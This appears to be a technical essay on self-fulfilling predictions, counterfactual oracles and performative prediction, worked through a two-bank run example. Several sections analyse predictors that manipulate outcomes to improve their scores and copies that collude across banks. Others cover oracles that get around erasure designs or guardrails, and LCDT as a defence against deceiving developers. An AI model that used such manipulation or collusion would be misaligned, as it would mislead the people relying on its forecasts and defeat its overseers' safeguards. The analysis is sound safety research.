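The predictor is isolated if bank B closes, so that A's machine is the only one running f, and nobody reads its logs. The chance of a run is then 0.1 + 0.4 × (forecast at A). Because f can affect the run only through A's display, blanking the display and blanking the function both give a chance of 0.1.

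*A copy.* With B open again, a second path runs through B's display, so blanking only A's display gives 1/6. Blanking both displays gives 0.1. This is an ordinary physical intervention, since a technician could switch off both screens. A copy whose output nobody sees would not matter, because no path would lead from it to the run.

The forecast can still reach depositors through a repeated or rephrased question. Suppose B is closed and A's display is blank, but the manager asks the machine for the chance that the week will pass *without* a run, subtracts the answer from 1, and posts the result in the lobby. The forecast chance of a run is then 1/6 again. If the manager does this only half the time, the forecast must satisfy q = 0.1 + 0.2q, which gives 0.125.

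The question about the week without a run is a different input to f, so blanking f's answer to the first question would not remove its answer to this one. A logical intervention therefore also has to specify which of f's answers it covers. Bengio and colleagues face a similar choice, because withholding the release for one query does not affect the release for a rephrased query.

Armstrong and O'Rourke let users ask many questions at once. A single erasure hides all the answers, and the reward is the sum of the scores. This works for questions asked together, but it doesn't cover a question that someone thinks of the next day, after seeing that the answers were erased.

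*A reader who simulates the predictor.* Suppose B is closed and a quarter of A's depositors have f on their phones. They run it on the public data and react to the result as they would to the display. With A's display blank, the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.1q. Setting this equal to q gives an answer of 1/9, or about 0.11. The modeler could add the phones to the list of registers, but if a depositor works out f(x) in her head, there is no device to add.

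A depositor may instead only guess the forecast from years of past displays, as the manager did in an earlier example. Her guess affects the baseline, but this week's forecast doesn't influence the outcome through it, so the second demand allows the guess. A modeler who wanted to remove the effect of the predictor's whole history would have to blank the past displays too.

### Register, function and program

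The register reading meets the first demand. A display can be blank while f(x) is 0.5, and the equations for the banks then determine the chance of a run.

Its weakness is the second demand, which blanking one register meets only if nothing else carries f(x) to the outcome. Copies, repeated questions and simulations all carry it there too.

The argument for the logical reading rests on the assumption that a forecast's influence includes everything that depends on what f returns. If so, only blanking f everywhere is certain to remove all of that influence, and the answer for the two banks must be 0.1.

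A causal decision theorist can reject the premise because, on her view, A's forecast does not influence B's display; the two only share a common cause. A's no-influence world then already contains no influence from A, and 1/6 is a legitimate answer. She takes "the forecast" to be the number on A's screen, while the defender of the logical reading takes it to be what f returns.

The second meaning fits better when one designer chooses a single program for both banks. The designer cannot raise A's forecast without changing B's, so the target moves by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to q. If each bank developed its own program independently, the designer of A's program could take B's forecast as given.

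The logical reading meets the first demand less well. If f(x) = 0.5, no consistent world has f returning a blank on x. This is especially clear in Bengio and colleagues' design, which defines the trained predictor Q as a function that always returns a number strictly between 0 and 1. Only the released output can be "noprediction". A predictor that conditions on "Q returned a blank" therefore conditions on an impossible event, which leads back to the 0/0 problem.

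The program reading falls between the two. Someone could install a program at bank A that always returns a blank, so the supposition is consistent. Installing it would remove more than a blank display does, because it would also change what people learn by inspecting the program. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes this point about Newcomb's problem. It gives the player's decision theory its own node, with an arrow to the prediction, because the predictor may detect signs that the theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity. If someone changed the player's decision theory from outside, the prediction could change with it and remain accurate.

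The auditor from the earlier bank example plays a similar role, and the chance of a run again rises by 0.2 times the published average. Suppose f averages 0.5 on the auditor's test weeks, whatever it returns this week.

- If A's display is blank, the auditor's number is still 0.5. The answer must satisfy q = 0.1 + 0.4q + 0.1, so q is 1/3.
- If A's program always returns a blank, the auditor has nothing to publish. The answer must satisfy q = 0.1 + 0.4q, so q is 1/6.
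- If f returns a blank on every input wherever anyone runs it, the answer is 0.1.

When people can list every register through which the forecast could reach the outcome, the most workable definition is to blank all of them. This supposition is consistent, and it meets the second demand if the list is complete. If the list misses a register, some influence remains, and its size depends on how strongly people react to that register. Omitting the display at B leaves 0.4q in the target, while omitting the phones leaves only 0.1q. Nobody could be sure that the list was complete for a widely copied model whose answers people can reproduce or guess.

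### Whether the blank world is the wrong one

Even a coherent target may not be what the reader wants. Heitzig objects that the forecast describes a world its readers do not live in, and argues that people consult a predictor to learn something and act on it. In the bank example, depositors who read 0.1 on both displays face a 0.18 chance of a run.

This objection is compatible with both demands, because a false assumption can be consistent and the forecast can still have no effect in the world it describes. Heitzig's complaint is about usefulness. He would let forecasts keep their influence but remove the predictor's freedom to choose among several self-consistent forecasts.

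Heitzig proposes a set of probabilities instead, which readers may narrow to any subset and act on that subset alone. He calls a set strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers do this. The subset may be empty, which represents a refusal to answer, so every strongly self-consistent set includes the no-information baseline.

The predictor reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one exists, because a larger set allows every narrowing that a smaller one does and so produces at least the same reactions. If the forecast has no effect on the outcome, the set contains a single number.

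Heitzig illustrates this with a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. If she is told 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number becomes the true probability, and with no answer it is 0.4. The smallest set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because repeated updating from 0.4 leads down to 0.1. A second version, which must include every self-consistent forecast, runs from 0.1 to 0.9. He leaves open which version is better, so a designer would have to choose one in advance.

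A baseline can still be informative to a reader who knows it is one. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) points out that it is easy to interpret, because it describes what would have happened had nobody seen the prediction, and there are "no loops in the definition". He also suggests comparing the prediction that assumes an erasure with the one that does not, to estimate how far the prediction could manipulate the outcome. In the bank example, the baseline is 0.1 and the announced forecast is 0.5, so most of the risk in the announced forecast comes from announcing it. A reader who knows how depositors react can also use the baseline to calculate the effect of any particular announcement.

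Some questions have the same best answer whether or not people read that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these questions "top answer preserving". For example, a predictor that aims at the baseline answers no when asked whether a run is more likely than not. That answer is still correct after both banks publish 0.1, although 0.1 is no longer the correct probability.

The baseline is most useful for warnings. Holtman notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because people act on them. In the social-distancing example, many cases are certain if nobody publishes a forecast, so the baseline is 1. A government that reads this imposes distancing and prevents the outbreak. Heitzig's smallest set here contains both 0 and 1, which gives the government no guidance unless it also knows which value goes with which response.

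Heitzig's objection is much stronger in the founder's case. She wants to know how her startup will do once she and her investors have read the answer, and she can't learn that from the 0.4. A baseline forecast would help her only if it came with an account of how everyone would react.

Heitzig's set still depends on the choice of what to blank, because it starts from the baseline. The earlier interval for bank A, 0.3 to 0.5, holds if a refusal to answer blanks only A's display and B's stays at 0.5. If a refusal blanks both displays, the baseline is 0.1 and the interval is 0.1 to 0.5.

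## What a predictor can exploit under each reading

A strategic predictor compares possible answers and returns the one with the best expected score. The choice between register and function affects this comparison in two ways. First, it determines whether the scoring rule uses the outcome of the actual week or of a week in which A's display is blank. Second, it determines what else changes with the answer. When the predictor at bank A compares 0.98 with 0.1, it can compare by register, holding bank B's display fixed, or by function, supposing that f returns the other number wherever anyone computes it.

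The two choices differ in a threshold version of the bank example. Suppose a bank run has probability 0.98 if any displayed forecast exceeds 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. Both banks use f to make their forecasts, and a blank display counts as 0. The forecast is correct if both displays show 0.98 or if both show 0.1.

The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for 0.98 and 0.09 for 0.1. A predictor that can make either forecast correct therefore lowers its expected penalty by about 0.07 if it causes the bank run.

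### Six combinations

The table gives the answer with the lowest expected penalty for the predictor at bank A.

| World used for scoring | Comparison by register (B's display stays fixed) | Comparison by function (B's display changes too) |
|---|---|---|
| No null: both displays visible | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Register null: A's display blank | The correct forecast given B's display | 0.98 |
| Function null: both displays blank | 0.1 | 0.1 |

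With no null, A's display can cause a run by itself. If B shows 0.1, A can cut its penalty from 0.09 to 0.0196 by forecasting 0.98. If B shows 0.98, the chance of a run is 0.98 whatever A shows, so A only needs to report that chance.

A's display is blank, so depositors don't see A's answer. Suppose B shows 0.1, so the chance of a run is 0.1. Reporting 0.98 would give an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.02² + 0.9 × 0.98², or about 0.86, so a predictor that holds B fixed gains nothing by misreporting. But if the predictor computes the penalty with f returning 0.98 everywhere, B also shows 0.98. Depositors read it, so the chance of a run in the scoring world is 0.98 and the expected penalty falls to 0.0196.

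With both displays blank, the chance of a run is 0.1 whatever f returns. The predictor cannot reduce its penalty below 0.09, because no answer can make the outcome easier to predict.

A predictor can influence the outcome only if, in the scoring world, a directed path runs to the outcome from the variable the predictor treats as its choice. Without such a path, the probability of the outcome doesn't depend on the answer, so a proper scoring rule again rewards honesty. Blanking A's display removes every path to the outcome that starts at A's register. If the predictor instead treats its function f as its choice, preventing influence requires blocking every path from f, which is upstream of the register.

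The original equation for the banks, in which the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.4 × (forecast at A) + 0.4 × (forecast at B), shows that the comparison can matter even with no null. If p is the chance of a run and q is the forecast, the expected squared error is p − 2pq + q². With B's display fixed at 0.5, p is 0.3 + 0.4q, and the penalty becomes

0.3 − 0.2q + 0.2q²,

which is lowest at the self-consistent forecast, 0.5. If B's display changes too, p is 0.1 + 0.8q, and the penalty becomes

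0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q².

This is highest at 0.5, where it is 0.25, and lowest at 0 and 1, where it is 0.1, so the honest forecast is the worst one available to a predictor that compares by function.

The register comparison gives the good result only when B shows exactly 0.5. If B shows s, the forecast with the lowest penalty at A is 2s − 0.5, or the nearest possible forecast. When B shows 0.6, the best forecast at A is 0.7, although the self-consistent forecast would be about 0.57. B's best reply to 0.7 is 0.9, and A's best reply to that is 1.

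If A's display is blank in the scoring world, comparing by register gives the honest answer of 1/6 from the earlier example, with a penalty of about 0.14. Comparing by function gives 0, with a penalty of 0.1, because a lower answer from f also lowers B's display and makes a run less likely. This distortion protects the banks only by coincidence, since the predictor chooses answers that make the outcome easier to predict.

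A predictor could also compare whole programs for A's machine, including their effects through the auditor. In the threshold example with both displays blanked, suppose depositors treat the auditor's published average like a displayed forecast. A program that returns 0.98 on the auditor's test weeks pushes that average above 0.5 and makes a run almost certain. Nobody scores the test-week answers, so the program can inflate them without penalty and then correctly forecast 0.98 for this week.

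### Feedback between honest forecasters

An honest forecaster reports the probability it has estimated and does not search for the answer that would score best. Hudson and Treutlein illustrate the difference with a question that has two self-consistent answers, an 80 percent and a 30 percent chance of some event. A predictor that maximizes its expected score reports 80 percent, because the outcome is less uncertain at 80 percent than at 30 percent. An honest forecaster has no reason to prefer either answer and needs some other way to choose.

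Heitzig's procedure for simple cases settles the choice in advance. In the threshold example, it starts from the baseline of 0.1. Feeding 0.1 back in gives 0.1, so the procedure returns 0.1. But if the baseline leaves only A's display blank and B shows 0.98, the procedure starts at 0.98 and stays there.

The two companies' oracles for semiconductor prices have this difficulty because each blanks only its own answer. Each published forecast moves the market that the other oracle predicts, so the dependence between them is ordinary causation. It can arise even if the companies share no code and neither oracle is strategic.

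The banks can get stuck in the same way. Suppose each program reads the other bank's display before it forecasts, and a fault puts 0.98 on B's screen. A's predictor blanks only its own display in its scoring world, where B's screen still shows 0.98, so its honest forecast is 0.98. After a technician repairs B's screen, B's program reads the 0.98 at A, and its honest forecast is also 0.98. Both forecasts therefore stay high after the repair, and the danger of a run remains.

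Hudson and Treutlein conclude that two such oracles end up at a fixed point. This is true in the threshold example, because one high forecast frightens depositors as much as two do, but not in general. With the original equation, the two predictors settle on 1/6, which is no longer correct once both banks publish it.

Their chain of replacement oracles requires only one oracle in the real world. It works because that oracle's absence would cause people to replace it, and the replacement would repeat the original's reasoning. Again, the oracle only has to forecast honestly for this to happen.

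The original predictor's answer depends on the length of the chain. Suppose a single bank's chance of a run is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the displayed forecast, and people eventually stop building replacements. The last predictor in the chain returns 0.1, the chance of a run when no forecast is displayed. The one before it returns 0.18, the chance when people read 0.1, and the one before that returns 0.244. With nine replacements, the original predictor returns about 0.45, close to the self-consistent forecast of 0.5. In the threshold example, every predictor in a finite chain returns 0.1, but an endless chain has no last predictor to start from, so 0.1 and 0.98 are both possible.

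Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) explains that hiding an oracle's answer amounts to selecting that episode for training. A commenter on the post points out a related problem: several groups might each build such an oracle for the stock market, using separate random draws to decide when to hide its answers. When one group hides its oracle's answer, the other oracles' answers remain visible, so the oracles learn from each other's effects and may end up making manipulative predictions. The commenter says they have no detailed model of how this would happen.

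In the threshold example, suppose each bank independently hides its forecast in 1 percent of weeks, and A learns only from the weeks in which its own forecast is hidden. B's display is still visible in 99 percent of those weeks. If B shows 0.98, runs occur in 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 97 percent, of A's training weeks. A therefore learns to forecast 0.97, and B learns the same from A. Neither predictor has to act strategically for this to happen, because the other's visible display causes the runs. If one lottery hid both forecasts at once, as the comment suggests, runs would occur in only 10 percent of the training weeks.

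### Bargains between copies

The predictors in these examples stay at 0.98 once something has moved them there, but strategic predictors that compare by function could move there by themselves.

Suppose the two banks again hide their forecasts independently in 1 percent of weeks, and each predictor is scored only when its own forecast is hidden. If f returns 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.09. If f returns 0.98, the penalty is 0.0196 when the other bank's forecast is visible and about 0.86 when both are hidden. The average over scored weeks is 0.028, less than a third of 0.09.

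Neither predictor can reach this result by changing only its own register. If A returns 0.98 while B returns 0.1, A's penalty in its scored weeks is about 0.86. A's visible forecasts cause runs only in weeks that do not count toward A's score, but some of those weeks count toward B's. Each predictor's visible answers therefore make the other's hidden answers easier to get right, and both benefit if both return 0.98. They can cooperate in this way only if they treat their answers as linked, either because they run the same function or because each can predict the other.

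Oracles that write text could do more damage. Each could use its visible answers to persuade people to build an AI system that gives the other oracle the highest possible reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design sets an oracle's reward to zero whenever people read its answer, but this doesn't stop one oracle from increasing another's reward.

Making one predictor compare by register does not solve the problem if the others don't. Suppose A holds B's display fixed, and B's program openly commits to forecasting 0.98. A reads the commitment and honestly forecasts 0.98 too. In the weeks when B's forecast is hidden, A's display then causes runs, so B's 0.98 is nearly always right. B gains by committing because it can predict how A will respond.

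A can avoid this with a mixed procedure. It first supposes that f returns a default answer everywhere, including in B's model of A, and works out how B would respond. Then it holds B's response fixed and chooses its own answer. If the default is blank, B gains nothing by answering 0.98, so A expects 0.1 from B and returns 0.1. The procedure has two weaknesses. If the default is 0.98, both predictors stay at 0.98. And if B answers 0.98 for another reason, A will have ruled out that forecast and will be wrong about the run.

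Similar links can arise without an exact copy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns that hiding a model's answer may not be enough if other models predict what it would have said and people read those models' answers. An honest forecast must then still account for the hidden answer. A predictor would choose its hidden answer to make the world easier to predict only if it were strategic and treated the other models' answers as depending on its own.

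Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking only about the past, which a new forecast cannot affect. Suppose A's machine is new, and someone asks it for the chance that a run happened last week, when only B was running f. A predictor that compares by register has nothing to exploit, but one that compares by function can infer that if f returns 0.98 on last week's data, then B showed 0.98 last week and a run almost certainly followed. Hubinger and colleagues regard such correlations as essentially equivalent to the original problem of self-fulfilling prophecies. In the bank example, including B's old forecast in the data would easily avoid the problem, provided the predictor treats recorded facts as fixed.

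Copies can also be the same machine at different times. Developers might try to make a predictor myopic, so that it optimizes each forecast only for that forecast's score. Suppose a slight misreport adds 0.01 to this week's penalty but makes next week's question easier, which cuts next week's penalty by 0.03. A myopic predictor that compares by register never makes this misreport. One that compares by function evaluates the misreport as if it had also misreported last week, so it calculates a net saving of 0.02 this week. Hudson and Treutlein think such cooperation is especially likely if the predictor expects more questions before the first one resolves. They expect predictors that exploit these links to be capable of subtle, long-term manipulation, and purely causal ones to be more likely to make overt self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments.

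In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, another commenter describes a strategy that does not involve cooperation. An oracle that optimizes only for its current score might cause someone to run many "luckier" copies of it, which are almost certain to answer correctly because the right answer is already stored inside them. If the oracle cannot tell which copy it is, creating more lucky copies raises the chance that it is one of them. This requires a strategic predictor that is uncertain about its own place in the world. Neither comparison in the table covers this case, since both assume that the predictor knows which machine it is.

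### Ignoring both copies and readers

Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world it describes. They equate this with following a "lonely" causal decision theory. Because the theory is causal, the predictor ignores any link to its copies. "Lonely" means that the predictor also ignores its influence on other agents, such as the people who read its forecasts.

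*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) defines LCDT as a change to the agent's causal graph. The agent starts with an accurate graph with the decision nodes marked. It finds every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last arrow in each. To predict how those agents behave, it assumes a fixed probability distribution over its own decision and averages their behavior over it. Then it chooses the best action in the altered graph.

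One of their test problems shows why this might prevent deception. An agent earns a point each time it matches a human's choice. If it fails every early round, the human in the last round will copy the agent and guarantee it a larger reward. An ordinary causal agent therefore fails the early rounds on purpose. A lonely causal agent assumes that it cannot affect the last human's choice, so it matches the human whenever it can.

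In the threshold example, the arrows to cut are those into the depositors' decisions. Suppose the predictor assumes a 5 percent chance that some display exceeds 0.5. It then calculates the chance of a run as 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.144, whatever answer it considers, so it gains nothing by misreporting. But if it assumes a 50 percent chance, the result is 0.54. Both banks display 0.54, which exceeds the threshold and raises the actual chance of a run to 0.98, even though the predictor has no incentive to cause one. The same happens for any assumed chance above about 45 percent.

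Shimi and Hubinger concede that it is unclear how to calculate the distribution an agent should assume over its own decision. They add that the choice of distribution makes no difference in their test problems, but that it can matter when the agent and another agent downstream both affect the same later result. A forecaster's score is such a result, since it depends directly on the forecast and on what the readers do.

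Blindness leaves another problem unsolved when the distribution isn't fixed. Hudson and Treutlein describe a predictor that models the world accurately, including the machine it runs on, but does not recognize that machine as itself. It may still look for a forecast that matches the machine's output. In the threshold example, it could settle on either 0.1 or 0.98, though the score would no longer favor 0.98.

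In a comment on the proposal, Holtman compares it with the counterfactual oracle. The oracle breaks the first link in the chain from an answer to human decisions, while lonely causal decision theory breaks the last. In the bank example, cutting the first link, which leads to A's display, leaves a path through B's display. Cutting all the last links, which lead into the depositors' decisions, blocks the paths through both displays. Cutting first links requires a complete list of the predictor's copies, while cutting last links requires a complete list of the agents who might react.

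Many of the objections begin with that list. The theory works only if the model marks agents correctly. A model that represents a person as a collection of cells has no decision node to cut, so the predictor could manipulate that person as it would any other mechanism. Software raises the same problem. Suppose many depositors use an app that automatically withdraws their savings when a display exceeds 0.5, and these withdrawals alone are enough to cause a run. If the model does not mark the app as an agent, the path from A's display to the run stays open, and 0.98 again gives the lowest penalty.

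An agent can also change the effects of people's decisions without influencing the decisions themselves. In one commenter's example, an agent secretly rewires two buttons to swap their effects, so a person presses the button they would have pressed anyway but gets the other button's result.

The altered graph can also be incoherent. In another example from the comments, an agent burns someone's kite but must still expect the owner to fly it with the same probability as before. Holtman pictures the owner going through the motions with an invisible kite. He says such a graph still yields a score for every action, but the scores may be strange. Hubinger accepts the incoherence because the agent uses the altered graph only to make decisions and uses an accurate one for learning.

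An agent that ignores its effects on people would accept any amount of harm to them for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replies that the theory is meant to prevent deception, not to produce good goals. An agent that does not try to fool its developers will show its harmful behavior during training, when they can still correct it. This answer is less reassuring if the harm depends on conditions that arise only after deployment, such as a second bank installing the same program.

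Another objection in the comments is that an outsider could run a thousand simulated copies of the agent and use a simple, automatic rule to reward them for a particular action. Because the rule is not an agent, the theory does not cut any arrow to it, so an agent that suspects it is one of these copies may do what the outsider wants.

The theory makes an agent less useful for general tasks, since the agent would see no point in asking a person to open a door. This matters less for a predictor, which is meant to describe what people do. But the score has to come from an automatic comparison with the outcome, because, as Holtman notes, a lonely agent scored by a human judge would consider all answers equally good. Hubinger and colleagues doubt, however, that developers could control which decision theory a predictive model learns, or even that "decision theory" is the right concept for it.

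### Two guarded predictors

Bengio and colleagues rely instead on the Guardrail and on training that never rewards Q for the effects of its forecasts. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that such predictors are rare. They add that Q keeps no memory between queries, which makes multi-query strategies harder. They leave deployments of several interacting predictors to future work.

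The threshold example shows what that future work would have to cover. Suppose both banks use the system, and each Q predicts that the other bank will show 0.1. Both 0.1 and 0.98 are self-consistent releases. A Scaffold that selects the less harmful one would choose 0.1. Even if it chose 0.98, the Guardrail would withhold the number, because showing it would raise the log-odds of a run by about 6.1 compared with a blank display, far above the threshold of 1 in the earlier example.

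Now suppose each Q predicts that the other bank will show 0.98. The chance of a run is then 0.98 whatever A displays, even if the display is blank, so 0.98 is the only self-consistent answer. A's Guardrail therefore calculates no increase in harm and releases the number, and B's does the same. Both forecasts are correct and neither system has underestimated the harm of its own release, yet a run is almost certain. The Guardrails would catch the problem if each compared its release with a world in which *both* displays were blank, since the increase would again be 6.1. Each would need information about which other systems to include in that comparison.

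## Which counterfactual training responds to

The strategic predictors at the banks choose a forecast by comparing possible answers. Training instead adjusts a program's weights in many small steps, each meant to lower a penalty. Because a single step usually changes the answers to many inputs, training compares programs, even if it calculates the penalty one forecast at a time.

The other changes in that comparison depend on which banks receive the new weights. If a vendor sends every update to both banks, each training step is a program intervention at A and B together, or at A alone if only bank A gets the updates. A machine that computes the same function but receives no updates keeps giving its old answers, so no training step is a logical intervention.

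### Two terms in the gradient

Let θ stand for the weights, q for the forecast they produce this week, and p for the chance of a run once people have read the forecast. Because people react, p depends on θ too. The expected Brier penalty is

L(θ) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Training calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient has two parts:

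dL/dθ = 2(q − p) × dq/dθ + (1 − 2q) × dp/dθ.

The first part, the accuracy term, moves the forecast toward the chance of a run, treating that chance as fixed. The second part, the effect term, comes from the program's influence on the outcome. If the forecast is above one half, a higher chance of a run lowers the penalty, so the effect term pushes the weights toward causing runs. If the forecast is below one half, it pushes them toward preventing runs.

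Suppose both banks receive every update and the program currently returns 0.6. The chance of a run is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. Per unit of change in the forecast, the accuracy term is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 and the effect term is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16. The accuracy term alone would lower the forecast toward the self-consistent 0.5. But the two terms sum to −0.12, so a step along the full gradient raises the forecast, and later steps take it to 1.

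Now suppose only bank A receives updates and B keeps showing 0.5. The chance of a run is 0.54, the accuracy term is 0.12, and the effect term is −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08. The sum is 0.04, and A's forecast falls back to 0.5. The update changes direction because B's forecast no longer changes along with A's.

The auditor adds a third route by which the weights θ can affect p, and this route contributes to dp/dθ. If the auditor publishes the program's average forecast on past weeks, the effect term can reward a change in weights that raises this average without changing this week's forecast. Setting this week's display directly would not produce that reward, whatever the value.

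Other proper scoring rules have the same two terms. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues use a known result that the expected score of any such rule has the form G(q) + G′(q)(p − q), where G is a convex function. Its slope in q is

G″(q)(p − q) + G′(q) × dp/dq.

At a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the terms cancel, so the error |p − q| equals |G′/G″| times the strength of the forecast's influence. A designer can make this error as small as she likes by choosing an exponential G with a small enough G′/G″, but accuracy then matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a small enough error has this problem, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

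### Removing the effect term

When training uses a fixed set of past records, new weights cannot change what happened in those weeks, so dp/dθ is zero. The forecast settles at the rate of runs in the records, which depends on what people were reading at the time. That rate is 0.1 if both displays were blank and 0.26 if an older program showed 0.2 at both banks.

Once both banks show 0.26, the chance of a run becomes 0.308. Retraining on the newest records gives a forecast of 0.308, then about 0.346, and later forecasts approach 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such retraining converges if the true probability always moves by less than the forecast does. In the newspaper example, where the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent, retraining leads to 0.1 from any forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any forecast above it. The final forecast depends on the starting one, and no step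 favors the more predictable outcome.

Training can also use live outcomes. The program makes a forecast, people react, and the update treats the resulting outcome as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average update then contains only the accuracy term, even though the forecast influenced the outcome. They describe this with a stop-gradient, an operation in machine-learning software that passes a number on unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. Forecasts that start near a self-consistent forecast converge to it if the reaction there is weak enough. For the Brier score, the reaction is weak enough if the true probability moves less than the forecast does.

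When people act on a forecast, there is sometimes no accurate forecast for training to converge to. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Gradient descent would make the forecast fluctuate around the threshold, an observation Hudson credits to a 2021 paper by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like problems. With small steps, the forecast would be below 70 percent about five-sevenths of the time, because the upward steps are smaller than the downward ones, and about 70 percent of these patients would die.

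A predictor that minimized the full expected penalty would be worse for these patients. It would forecast a risk of death of exactly 70 percent, so they would not receive extra care, and 90 percent would die. Its expected Brier penalty would be 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold.

If the penalty counts only in blanked weeks, when nobody sees the forecast, as in Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, the effect term is zero for a single isolated predictor. With two banks, the effect term depends on whether B's display is blank too. The table assumes that both banks receive every update.

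| Weeks that count toward the penalty | Effect term | Where the forecast settles |
|---|---|---|
| Old records, both displays blank | Zero | 0.1 |
| Live, both displays visible, stop-gradient | Removed | 0.5 |
| Live, both displays visible, full gradient | Present | 0 or 1 |
| Live, only A's display blank, stop-gradient | Removed | 1/6 |
| Live, only A's display blank, full gradient | Present, through B | 0 |
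| Live, both displays blank | Zero | 0.1 |

A stop-gradient removes the reward for influence but leaves the influence in place, so the target is still a fixed point. Blanking every display removes the influence itself from the scored weeks, so even the full gradient cannot reward it.

### How the effect term comes back

A stop-gradient works only if the training method differentiates the score of each observed outcome. A method that favors forecasts that score well on average brings the effect term back. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning method that tries varied outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program that tried random forecasts, learned the average score of each and then picked the best would also be maximizing its score, including through its forecasts' influence on outcomes.

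The comparison can also take place outside the training run. Suppose developers search over training settings and keep those whose predictors earn the best total score. Even if every update contains a stop-gradient, the search selects for settings that produce influential predictors. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Krueger and colleagues (2020) with identifying such hidden incentives. Hudson cites the same work for population-based training, in which many models train in parallel and the better ones replace the worse. Hudson also names economic competition between developers as a selection pressure.

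At the banks, the result of such a selection depends on how many machines run each candidate, even when the candidates themselves stay the same. Suppose a developer tests two programs in separate towns, one that returns 0.5 and one that returns 0.9. If both banks in a town run the same candidate, the expected penalty is 0.25 for the first program and 0.154 for the second, so the developer keeps the second. If each candidate runs only at bank A while bank B shows 0.5, the expected penalties are 0.25 and 0.282, so the developer keeps the first.

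Oesterheld and colleagues used the Brier score to simulate how far a forecast would stray from the true probability if training did minimize the full penalty. In the yes-or-no case, they made the true probability a linear function of the forecast and calculated the best-scoring forecast for each slope and each self-consistent value. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest error was half the slope. The bank example reaches this limit when B shows 0.75. The chance of a run then rises with A's forecast at a slope of 0.4. The best-scoring forecast at A is 1, which makes the chance of a run 0.8, so the error is 0.2. The self-consistent forecast would have been about 0.67.

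They also generated 1,000 random linear reactions among five possible outcomes and solved 948 of them within a two-minute limit. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 from the resulting probabilities and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between the lists of five numbers. These reactions are artificial, so the figures indicate how large the problem can be, but real forecasters may have much less influence.

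### Outcomes that depend on the whole model

The gradient split treats p as a function of all the weights. This is the general setting that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 as performative prediction. Deploying a model h produces a distribution D(h) over inputs and outcomes, and their main restriction is that similar models must produce similar distributions. A model h is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on D(h), with that distribution held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the distribution it produces. Stable models therefore correspond to the accuracy term and optimal ones to the full gradient.

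Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study a narrower case. They assume a fixed function p*(x, ŷ) that gives the probability of the outcome for input x when the forecast is ŷ. The forecast can change the outcome but not the inputs, and two programs that return the same forecast for x have the same effect on x's outcome. The best forecast for each input can then be found separately, so comparing whole programs adds nothing to comparing their outputs.

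A single bank without an auditor fits this case. With the auditor, no such function exists, because the chance of a run also depends on answers to other inputs. Two banks that share updates also fit, and the function is 0.1 + 0.8ŷ if ŷ means the number on both displays. If ŷ means only the number at A, the function is 0.3 + 0.4ŷ as long as B shows 0.5. The notation is the same in both cases, so a modeler has to say which displays change.

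Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out a similar gap when people influence each other. For a person i with data x, they note that in general

E[Y_i | X_i = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Y_i | X_i = x, do(Ŷ_i = f_new(x))].

Intervening on the algorithm changes the program for everyone, while intervening on an output changes one person's forecast. Suppose a student's chance of graduating rises by 0.2 times her own forecast and by 0.1 times her classmates' average forecast. Raising only her forecast by 0.1 adds 0.02 to her chance. A new program that raises every forecast by 0.1 adds 0.03. Training on the outcomes of deployed programs responds to the 0.03 effect.

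Kim and Perdomo also separate learning how forecasts influence outcomes from choosing which forecast to issue. They prove that a learner can build a single model that predicts the outcome from the input and the forecast, and is good enough to find near-optimal forecasts for many different objectives. For the two banks, this model would contain the relation 0.1 + 0.8ŷ. Someone who wants to prevent runs would choose a forecast of 0, someone who wants the lowest Brier penalty would be indifferent between 0 and 1, and someone who wants self-consistency would choose 0.5. Kim and Perdomo's method needs data with randomly assigned forecasts.

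### What past records leave open

Training on a fixed dataset removes the reward for influence, but the predictor may also not learn what its influence is. Bengio and colleagues' predictor needs that knowledge because it must predict what would follow from each possible release. As in the example of the calm and troubled weeks, we cannot use a deterministic program's records to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, calls this an important obstacle in practice.

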